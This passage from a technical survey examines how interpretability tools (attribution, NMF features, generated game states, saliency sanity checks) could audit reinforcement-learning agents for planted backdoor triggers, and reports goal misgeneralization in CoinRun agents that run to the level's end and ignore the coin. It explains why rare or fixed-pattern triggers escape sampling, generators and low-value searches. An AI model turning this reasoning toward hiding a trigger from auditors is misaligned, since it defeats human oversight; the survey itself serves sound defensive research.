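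attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Ten evaluations of the gradient approximate the integral. This gives one number for each channel at each position, and the numbers add up to V(x) − F(0). A positive number ("good news") marks something that raises the estimated chance of reaching the coin, and a negative number ("bad news") marks something that lowers it. The same calculation works for an action's score, but the team mostly used it on the value.

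Thirty-two channels at every position are too many to watch during a game. To reduce them, the team sampled a few thousand frames at long intervals from the agent's play and arranged the numbers in a matrix M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices:

M ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

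Each row of H is a direction, a weighted mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position. Suppose there are three channels and the rows from three positions are (4, 0, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). The directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) reproduce these rows exactly. The first has strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions, and the second has strengths 0, 0 and 3.

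If M holds activations, the directions describe what the layer responds to. The team got better results by filling M with attributions, which also depend on whether a response affects the value. Attributions can be negative, so the team entered their positive and negative parts as separate rows. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels, so in this network NMF largely picks out the channels that matter.

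The team labelled each direction by hand after collecting dataset examples, cropped to the patch of screen around the strongest response. Some labels are simple, such as "Coin" and "Left edge of box", while others give alternatives, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "Velocity info or left edge of screen". When the team repeated the search separately for each position on the screen, they found that a feature for coins also responds to the speed square in the corner when the agent is running right at full speed. A label therefore describes what typically causes a strong response and may leave out other causes.

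The finished interface replays an episode with the features drawn over the screen in different colours, beside a timeline of the network's outputs and the actions taken.

### Failures and misperceptions

The agent fails about one level in 200. The team examined a few of these failures and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent had drifted too far right to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform where it was about to land slipped below the edge of the screen, and the agent fell short. The agent's network has no memory, so it can't keep track of objects that are out of view, which fits the explanations of the buzzsaw and platform failures. The agent also samples its actions from the policy's probabilities,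 so bad luck contributed to some failures. The team chose the published cases by hand.

To find errors that did not end an episode, the team searched for surprising time steps. Their measure, generalised advantage estimation, compares what happened after an action with what the value function had predicted. It is built from the term

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is the reward at time t plus the change in value, after discounting. The estimate for time t adds up this term and the later ones, with weights that shrink by about 5% per step. A very high or low total means that something unexpected happened or that the value function was wrong.

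The search found two brief misperceptions, which the team called hallucinations. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the agent's own figure, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the effect came from the figure. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

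These cases resemble accidental triggers on a small scale, since a harmless pattern sets off a response meant for something else. An auditor could use the same procedure that found them. The search would flag the time step, and the interface would show which feature was responsible and where. However, this works only if the pattern occurs in the recorded play and the auditor has the value function, which may not come with the policy.

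Attribution was also least orderly in these frames. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had large positive and negative scores at once. In such outlier frames, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside all the NMF directions, and the interface shows it as an unlabelled residual. The team suggested that this happens because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few odd frames hardly influence the directions. A large residual might be a useful warning in an audit, but it doesn't identify its cause.

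### Removing the buzzsaw feature

The Atari claims mostly went untested, whereas the CoinRun team tested two of its labels by editing the network. Let v be the direction for one feature, a list of 32 numbers. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes from any activation the part that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The team multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that this layer no longer receives the feature. They made one network without the buzzsaw feature and one without the feature for enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

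| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without left-moving-enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often, and its other failures did not increase. This is much better evidence than a plausible replay, because a wrong label would have produced a different pattern of failures. The enemy edit was less precise, because it also raised the rate of failures caused by enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn round.

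The last row shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws, measured by making them invisible. Failures from buzzsaws rose by 31.83 percentage points in that test and by 12.39 after the edit, so the edit achieved about 39% of the possible effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the feature in the interface does not capture.

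This incompleteness is a serious problem for an auditor. The interface captured only part of the mechanism that detects buzzsaws, even though buzzsaws are common, matter for survival and appear in thousands of sampled frames. It is unlikely to cover something rare any better. Removing a suspicious feature also would not guarantee that the behaviour was gone.

### Clouds of colour

All of this depends on frames from gameplay. The team also tried optimised feature visualisation, which doesn't need them, but got featureless clouds of colour. Only the first layer, which responds to simple local patterns, gave images comparable to those from a classifier trained on photographs.

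They tried many ways to improve the images, but none helped noticeably. They changed the amount of jitter between optimisation steps, penalised extreme colours, and optimised NMF directions instead of single channels. They also tried caricatures, which had worked on Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored classifiers. They retrained the agent on randomly generated artwork, added noise to its images, and briefly tried adversarial training.

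Their explanation is that CoinRun demands little visual ability. A network trained on photographs has to recognise a dog in many poses and lighting conditions, but a CoinRun buzzsaw always looks much the same, so a few well-chosen pixels can identify it. Such a shortcut works on the images the game can produce and behaves unpredictably on all others. The optimiser searches among all possible images, so it ends up with ones where the shortcut no longer corresponds to an object. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues identify another obstacle, which is that agents coordinate their actions over time. They train a generative model to supply realistic sequences of play.

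If this explanation is right, the same failure would make planted triggers harder to find in similar agents, because an agent can identify a grey corner or a small patch from a few pixels.

### The diversity hypothesis

The team noticed that only the layer that locates objects had readable features, and that CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. The artwork and rules hardly vary. To explain this, they proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that interpretable features tend to arise at any given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

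The reasoning is that a network trained on data with little variety can do well by memorising details. It can then succeed without features that generalise, and features that do not generalise are hard for a person to recognise. The team regarded the converse, that varied data produces recognisable features, as only a tendency, because a feature must also be useful before a network will learn it.

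They tested the idea by training on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features per network by whether each responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
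| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The agents trained on 100 levels still completed more than 99.9% of those levels. One had apparently memorised the number of time steps left in each level, and its features detected irrelevant background objects. An auditor who tested only on the training levels would have found nothing wrong with its play.

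The overall trend is strong, but the individual judgements are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value graph. They also stopped once the trend looked clear, which can exaggerate a trend. The team called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

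*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a later network with a similar five-layer design, trained on an unlimited supply of levels from Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys and then a gem. In the later convolutional layers, however, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, with a different strength for each. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, did not separate the objects either. In one test maze, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials, and adding a constant to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key in 94%.

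Unlimited levels were therefore not enough to give each object its own feature in those layers. This does not refute the hypothesis, because Heist always requires the keys in the same order, so its levels are less varied than one might expect from their number. Some channels in the first layer were also specific to one kind of key. But the study describes behaviour that depends on how strongly a shared channel responds, which would be hard to discover from a gallery of the strongest examples.

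### What a few thousand frames can contain

The features and their labels come from sampled frames, which sets a simple limit on what they can show. If a pattern appears in a fraction p of all frames, the probability that it appears at least once among n widely spaced frames is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a pattern seen once in a million frames and a sample of 3,000,

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. A 50% chance requires about 693,000 frames and a 95% chance about 3 million. Over 2 billion time steps of training, the same pattern would have appeared about 2,000 times. The network may thus have met it often enough to learn a response, while the auditor's sample almost certainly misses it.

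A computer can easily play 3 million frames of a simple game, but a larger sample solves only part of the problem. About three of those frames would contain the pattern. NMF is fitted to the whole matrix, and three frames barely affect the fit, so it is unlikely to produce a direction for them. Collecting the strongest examples is more likely to find them, because one extreme response is enough to put a frame in the gallery, provided that the auditor is looking at a channel that responds to the trigger. In a clean environment p is zero, so sampling more frames will not help.

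The diversity hypothesis also suggests that a trigger that always looks the same, such as a grey corner, would be hard to find, although this is an inference that the CoinRun team did not test on a planted trigger. The network can recognise such a trigger from a few memorised pixels without learning a general feature, and detectors of that kind were the ones that were hard to interpret. If the trigger were an arrangement of objects that appeared in many different settings during training, the network might learn a clearer feature for it, and an auditor with triggered frames would have a better chance of finding it.

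### Moving the coin

The coin was at the far right of every training level, so recorded play would look the same whether the agent was seeking the coin or running to the end. The interface had a feature for coins, and its usually positive attribution suggested that the agent was trying to reach the coin, but the recorded play could not confirm this.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), Koch, Langosco and colleagues separated the two by moving the coin. Their agents still avoided obstacles competently but tended to run on to the end of the level. In a related post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), jbkjr and Langosco report the same test on the network that the interface's designers had published. That network also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into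 it.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin had little effect on the behaviour of an agent trained in the usual way. They tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50%. Learning to avoid hazards could account for the difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one example, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

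*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the moved coin to define when an outcome is an agent's reason for acting. If the agent runs to the end in order to get the coin, it should stop running there when the coin is right in front of it. It does not stop, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its choice of policy.

Koch and colleagues found that agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

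A little variety in the training levels is not always enough to teach the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. In two of their three maze tasks, standard training still produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. They also prove that this can happen in principle. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a policy fails completely on a fraction α of levels, its average return falls by at most α. A training process that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore settle on that policy whenever α ≤ ε. The result concerns goals, not planted triggers, but the argument applies to bad behaviour in any sufficiently rare situation, because correcting it would barely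 raise the average return.

### Why a visible feature need not govern behaviour

jbkjr and Langosco then applied the CoinRun interface's methods to play with randomly placed coins. In ordinary levels one feature had clearly stood for coins. In the new levels several features included coins, some together with buzzsaws and some with coloured ground, and none picked out the coin regardless of its surroundings. The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. They called the feature results somewhat inconclusive, because the network was evidently sensitive to the coin in some way. The value over one episode was easier to read, and it rose much more when the right-hand wall came near than when the coin did.

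A reply to the post objected that the published network was trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from a later version without the speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. The analysis also used the new levels both to select features and to compute their attributions, so the old coin feature might still have had an effect too weak for it to be selected again. If its effect had fallen, either the early layers were responding less to the coin or the later layers were using that response less. The reply also warned that galleries of extreme examples can make an object look more important than it is. The examples for the feature labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" all contain buzzsaws, although the feature often responds to platforms without them.

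Koch and colleagues ran a larger test of the value function, comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient saliency maps for the value highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers could not tell from the maps alone whether the coin also mattered.

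The policy also doesn't have to follow the value function. Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value peaked just before the wall, where the coin normally is. An agent seeking the highest value would have stayed there or come back, but this one kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An attribution of the value can therefore be faithful to the value function and still mislead an auditor about what the agent will do. The interface can also explain action scores, but the coin always appears with the wall in ordinary levels, so a map for "right" would be no better at separating them.

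The CoinRun team had already described this difficulty in general terms. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same value on every training level and differ only when the coin is separated from the wall.

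The team removed the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies but not the one for coins, so the edits did not settle whether the agent was following the coin. Removing the coin feature in ordinary levels might have given an early hint, because if the agent had kept finishing them as before, the team would have had reason to doubt that it was following the coin.

More recent work separates what activates a feature from what the feature does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders in language models. Among features whose activating inputs and effects could both be interpreted reliably, 70.7% had effects that did not match the kind of input that activated them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions. It tests whether a model uses a feature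 by holding that feature at a high value while the model runs, which is called steering. Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour even if the auditor has no example of the situation in which it would matter. But to test a suspected trigger this way, the auditor must first have a feature that represents it.

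## Generating game states that expose a policy's weaknesses

Recorded play contains only the situations the agent encountered. To examine others, an auditor can generate new game states and search among them for ones that make the policy respond in a particular way. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) does this for agents that play Atari games or drive a simulated car.

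### Why an unconstrained search leaves the game

The obvious way to generate a state is to apply activation maximisation, the optimisation form of feature visualisation, to the score of an action. On CoinRun this produced only clouds of colour, and Rupprecht and colleagues had the same trouble with Atari agents. They tried blurring the image, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and jittering, rotating, scaling and cropping, but the search still produced images that strongly activated the network and looked nothing like the game.

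The CoinRun team's explanation fits here too, since training never corrected the network's scores on images that the game cannot draw. The search can change 84 × 84 pixels, and nearly every direction of change leads to such images. Rupprecht and colleagues add that the agents' features are too simple to reconstruct a frame. If a network responds to only a few shapes, maximising its output does not push the search to draw the rest of the screen correctly.

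### A generator trained on the agent's play

Their solution was to search only among images that a generative model can draw. For each game they trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, with about one action in ten chosen at random. Its encoder compresses a frame s into a code, which consists of a mean and a spread for each of 100 numbers. Its decoder turns a sample from that code back into a frame ŝ. Training minimises

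L(s) = L_p(s) + η L_a(s) + λ KL(f(s), N(0, I))

where f(s) is the code and η and λ are small weights. The KL term measures how far the code is from a standard normal distribution. Keeping it small means that codes drawn at random from that distribution also decode to plausible frames.

L_p compares ŝ with s pixel by pixel. An ordinary autoencoder tends to leave out the ball in Pong because it covers so few pixels, so L_p gives more weight to pixels with high gradient saliency. L_a compares the agent's outputs A on the two frames:

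L_a(s) = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖²

It grows when the agent responds differently to the reconstruction. To check the result, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Real frames | Ordinary autoencoder | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

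The reconstructions keep everything the agent needs in Pong and Atlantis. In Q*bert the agent's score falls by half, so the generator must be losing or distorting something important, which makes its pictures a less reliable guide to that agent.

### Choosing what to search for

Once the generator is ready, the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. It optimises a target function T of the agent's outputs, plus a penalty that keeps the code close to the normal distribution. The auditor chooses T. For an agent that gives its m actions the values q₁, …, q_m, several targets use

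M(q) = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

which is a smooth version of the largest value. The larger β is, the closer M comes to the true maximum. In the same way, −M(−q) is a smooth version of the smallest value.

| Target | What the search does | States it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| T⁺ | Raises the smallest value | Good whatever the agent does |
| T⁻ | Lowers the largest value | Bad whatever the agent does |
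| T± | Widens the gap between largest and smallest | Very good or very bad, depending on the action |
| S⁺ and S⁻ | Raise or lower the sum of the values | Good or bad if the agent acts at random |
| Single action | Raises the value of one action | Suited to that action, such as braking |

The table follows the paper's descriptions, which some of the signs in its formulas do not match. In the fighting game Kung Fu Master, the T± search produced a state in which the player is in poor health with enemies on both sides, and the order of attack is critical.

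All these values are the agent's own estimates, so T⁻ finds states to which the network assigns very low value, which are not necessarily dangerous. If an attacker plants a backdoor by rewarding the triggered response during training, the network learns to assign triggered states a high value, and a search for low values will miss them.

### Low oxygen in Seaquest

This method exposed the Seaquest agent that had not learned to surface for air, one of the few tested cases in Atrey and colleagues' survey. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states that gave "up" a high value, the oxygen gauge was low in many of the results, as expected if the agent surfaces for air. But the gauge was also low in many states generated for the other actions, which prompted the test games in which the agent mostly suffocated.

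Nobody had planted this fault or known about it beforehand, and running the agent confirmed that it was real. However, the fault was not rare. It caused most of the agent's deaths, so it would have shown up in a handful of complete games. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training frames would also have revealed it, although reviewing a few generated samples is quicker than reviewing 10,000 frames.

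The pictures are also weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that regularly runs out of air probably spends much of its time low on air, so a low gauge may have been common in the training frames and in random samples from the generator. The paper does not compare the optimised samples with random ones.

### Careful and distracted pedestrians

The team built a 3D driving simulator and trained one agent to drive fast without swerving or hitting people who crossed the road. States generated for braking mostly contained cars and people, but one of the three published samples showed an empty road. The team took this as a sign of needless braking, a familiar problem in automated driving, but reported no test drive to confirm it.

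In the second experiment, the team knew what was missing from the agent's training. Pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming, to imitate data from real roads, where people seldom run in front of cars. The team then used T⁻ to generate states with a low expected return and published 16 of them. These showed traffic lights, junctions and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The team concluded that the agent did not recognise pedestrians as a danger. When the team tested it in another environment, where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over, though the paper does not say how often.

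The test drive confirms the fault, but the generated states are poor evidence for it, because the diagnosis rests on what was missing from them. If the generator was trained on frames of the agent driving among careful pedestrians, as the method implies, those frames contained few or no near-collisions with people. A generator trained on frames from a perfectly safe driver in the same environment might also have produced no near-collisions. The team could have checked this by training a second agent among distracted pedestrians and applying the same generator to it. Without that check, the samples mainly show a gap in the agent's experience, and the paper describes the finding as a bias in the training data.

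Distracted pedestrians exposed the agent's weakness. They were absent from its training but frequent in an environment designed to produce them. The failure resembles a hidden trigger, but it occurred because the agent had never learned to stop for distracted pedestrians, not because it had a special response to them.

### Triggers outside the generator's training frames

Rupprecht and colleagues did not test their method on a backdoor. In a clean environment, the generator's training frames would not contain the trigger, and the mathematics suggests what would happen. Suppose that the trigger is a grey patch in a corner that is always black in normal play. The search changes the code x in a direction that depends on

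∂T/∂x = Σ (∂T/∂p)(∂p/∂x), summed over the pixels p of the generated frame

A decoder trained only on black corners will learn to draw the corner black whatever the code is. ∂p/∂x is then about zero there, so the corner adds almost nothing to the sum, however strongly the policy would respond to a grey one. The term L_a, which keeps the generated frames meaningful to the agent, would also help keep the trigger out of them. If the decoder happened to draw a grey corner during training, the agent's outputs would change and L_a would rise, so training would push the corner back to black.

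A generator is more likely to produce a trigger that arranges familiar objects in an unusual way. The generated driving scenes differed from their closest training frames in 25% of pixels on average, so the generator does more than copy. In Seaquest, one generated frame resembled a training frame but had its enemies in different places. The generator in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* once drew two player submarines, although no training frame had more than one. A similar accident might produce Ashcraft and Karra's lava cross, because individual lava squares appear in the normal game. But the counterfactual generator sometimes left out small objects, such as shots in Space Invaders, even though they were common in its training data.

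*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a backdoor defence for agents that control mobile networks, uses the same separation between clean and triggered states. It assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the subspace of clean states, and its results held up with as few as eight clean states. Under that assumption, clean data can help a defender neutralise a trigger, but a generator confined to the clean subspace could never produce one.

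Models trained on far broader data remove part of this limit. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a general image editor to change a robot's ordinary camera images, for instance by adding a person or a large black bin. They predicted the robot's success rate from how far the edited images lay from normal ones in the policy's internal representation. In more than 500 trials with real robots, covering twelve kinds of change, the predictions were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. Some results were hard to guess. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

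*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a video model to predict what the cameras would show as a robot acts in an edited scene. The team added objects that were not in the policies' training data and checked the system's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. When told to pick up an unfamiliar object, one policy often reached for a familiar one, such as a banana instead of a pink brush.

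These systems can generate a trigger that is missing from the robot's own data, but only if someone asks for it. Majumdar and colleagues let the tester choose which changes to make. For its safety tests, the Google DeepMind team used a language model to filter generated scenarios for hazards such as knives and hot objects. A planted trigger need not look hazardous, so neither procedure is particularly likely to include it. The alternative is to search for the trigger directly, using the policy's own responses as a guide, without a generator of natural scenes.

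### Drones that would not turn left

Unconstrained optimisation can produce readable pictures of a policy if the policy is simple enough. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained simulated drones to collect cubes by moving left, forward or right. Of the three policies, one collected nearly all the cubes, one was barely trained, and one collected only cubes that were ahead or to the right and avoided those on the left.

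For each action, the team optimised an image to maximise that action's probability. For the good policy, a block on one side of the view triggered a move to that side. For the barely trained policy, every image was noise. For the third policy, only the image for "right" made sense. The image for "left" showed a small response to something on the left, but "forward" remained more probable. These images may have worked because the policy mainly had to tell which part of the view a large object blocked.

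The team knew about the fault in advance because they had trained the policy to have it. The paper also attributes it to a learning rate that was too high, which locked in early successes with the other two actions. The optimised images helped to describe the fault, but a short flight would have revealed it, because the situation that exposed it, a cube on the left, was part of the normal task. A separate map of ordinary camera frames, coloured by the policy's chosen action, contained no "left" at all.

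### Decoys for a gridworld transformer

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* is a better example of discovery, because it used a network's weights to predict inputs that had never occurred in training. MemoryDT is a transformer that learned to imitate recorded play in a grid world. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. The first object is therefore an instruction that the agent sees only at the start.

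Each type of object at each position has its own learned vector of 256 numbers, and the network receives the sum of the vectors for everything in view rather than pixels. The study used principal component analysis on the vectors for keys and balls at positions where the instruction can appear, to find the direction along which they varied most. This direction separated keys from balls regardless of position, which suggested that the network recognises the instruction by how far the summed input lies along it.

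If so, two decoys should mislead it. When the instruction is a key, an experimenter can add balls at two other positions where an instruction might appear from a different viewpoint. No training frame contained this combination. Let D be the difference between the network's scores for left and right at the end of the corridor. The study measured

effect = (D with decoys − D originally) / (D with the instruction swapped − D originally)

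which is 0 if the decoys do nothing and 1 if they work as well as replacing the key with a ball. With two decoys, most effects were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the best was 0.92. Changing the feature directly inside the network had similar effects, and the decoys also misled a second model trained on the same data. Single decoys were less predictable. In one case, a key had an effect of 0.43 in one position and only 0.03 in the other.

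Nobody had planted this weakness or seen it in play. The researchers tested their prediction by running the network only on prepared sequences that ended at the choice between left and right, so they did not measure how often it would go on to reach the wrong object.

The decoys exploit a feature central to the ordinary task, which made it easier to find than a trigger would be. The input format might help with finding a trigger too. Vectors seldom used in training stayed short while some others grew, so an auditor could look for long vectors that belong to objects absent from normal play. The study found one candidate, a ball in a position where it should appear only if the agent has moved it. That is not a sign of a backdoor, but a planted trigger object might also have a long vector. A policy that takes pixels as input has no such list of objects to inspect.

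### A ship the agent could not see

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* reports that generated Space Invaders screens raised the share of non-experts who identified a flawed agent from 57% to 90%. The researchers planted the flaw by masking the part of the screen that contains the agent's ship. They chose this flaw after trying others. Hiding half the screen made the agent play only in the visible half, and hiding the bullets made it stay under the barriers, so people could spot both faults by watching. Hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were. The agent that couldn't see its own ship scored about as well as the normal one and looked normal in play.

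To generate a screen, one network removes from a frame whatever would predict the agent's action, and another redraws the frame from what is left and a new set of action probabilities. In principle, this changes only what matters to the agent's choice of action. The ship moved in screens generated for the normal agent but never in those generated for the flawed one.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later fed screens from this method back to the two agents. Only 18% of the screens made the normal agent choose the intended action, and 17% did so for the flawed agent. Participants had therefore reached the right answer from screens whose labels were mostly wrong. Huber and colleagues think the method still worked because it reliably left the ignored object unchanged. Their own method also left that object unchanged, and it produced the intended action in 70% of cases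 for the normal agent and 53% for the flawed one.

The task was much easier than an audit. Participants knew that one of the two agents had a faulty sensor, and they chose the missing object from a list of four, so random guessing would get both the agent and the object right 12.5% of the time. The flaw was also present in every frame. Viewers can spot an ignored object in any generated screen if it stays still, but a trigger is something extra that must appear on the screen before they can notice the policy's response to it.

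The 90% figure is also not evidence that generated states are better than other explanations at finding faults. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that existing studies of this kind do not compare methods head-to-head on a controlled set of malfunctions. They propose to make this comparison by giving a language-model coding agent one method at a time and measuring how well it repairs deliberately broken agents.

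## Tests and proofs of whether an explanation tracks behaviour

In user studies, people can reach the right conclusion from an explanation that is mostly wrong, as happened with the Space Invaders screens. Other researchers therefore use computational tests of faithfulness, in which they change the network, the input or the environment and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

### Randomising the weights

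Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods by randomising the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the saliency map after each step with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has only memorised its images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

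Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at each ReLU in the backward pass, did not. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape shows through whatever the weights are. The signs of the scores, however, became random almost at once. Anyone who looked only at the size of the scores could have mistaken a map from a randomised network for one from a working network.

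Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. Randomising the output layer had little effect on the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, although that layer affects the agent's choice most directly. Huber and colleagues traced this weakness to the scoring formula by modifying the method in two ways. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes in all the actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

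This test can rule a method out, but passing it does not show that a method is faithful. The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and even guided backpropagation passed. The original procedure is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

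The main limitation of randomisation tests for an audit is that randomising a layer ruins the network's behaviour on every input, whereas a backdoor alters it on very few. An attribution map could respond to randomisation and still miss a backdoor entirely, which is why Denain and Steinhardt compared tampered classifiers with normal ones.

### Inserting and deleting pixels

Other tests change the input instead of the network. A deletion test removes pixels from most to least salient and records the probability of the agent's original action after each step. If the saliency map is right, this probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. An insertion test starts with every pixel removed and restores the most salient first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

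In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), Zuo, Khan and colleagues used both scores to evaluate VisionMask, a network trained to draw a separate saliency map for each action an agent could take. Its training favours small maps. The highlighted pixels alone should lead the agent to choose the map's action, and the remaining pixels alone should leave it with no preference among its actions. The team also measured accuracy, the share of frames in which the agent chooses the same action when it sees only the highlighted pixels.

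The table gives percentages for the platform game Super Mario Bros and the driving game Enduro. RISE is an older method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and credits the pixels that were visible when the output stayed high.

| Method | Mario: accuracy | Mario: deletion | Mario: insertion | Enduro: accuracy | Enduro: deletion | Enduro: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur-based | 16.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 | 27.4 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
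| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 | 90.3 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 | 98.7 | 32.9 | 41.2 |

VisionMask had the highest accuracy in all six environments tested, from 87.8% in the shooting game VizDoom to 99.6% in Seaquest. This is partly because it is trained for nearly the same thing that accuracy measures. Blur-based maps were designed to show where the network is sensitive, not to pick out regions that would let the agent still play if it saw nothing else.

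The three scores are also inconsistent with one another. In Enduro, accuracy ranges from 27.4% to 98.7%, but the deletion scores all lie within five points of each other. In Mario, RISE has the best deletion score, although its maps cover almost the whole screen and a viewer would learn very little from them.

In both tests, the experimenter must choose what replaces a removed pixel. Zuo and colleagues used the game's background. When they used black instead for Mario, VisionMask's insertion score fell from 67.5% to 51.7%, while its deletion score improved from 20.4% to 16.8% (lower is better).

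Huber and colleagues had found an even stronger effect. As they restored a frame's missing pixels, they measured how much higher the agent rated its chosen action than the state as a whole. In Pac-Man, SARFA averaged 1.70 when the missing pixels were black, against 0.06 for randomly generated maps. When the missing pixels were random noise, SARFA averaged −0.74 and the random maps −0.22. With noise, random maps beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The team had tried 4,918 combinations of settings beforehand, but no method did well on all versions of the test.

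An insertion score therefore measures how well a map predicts the agent's response to one kind of damage. The game would also never draw the damaged frames, the same concern that led Atrey and colleagues to alter the game's state instead.

### Matching actions or matching reward

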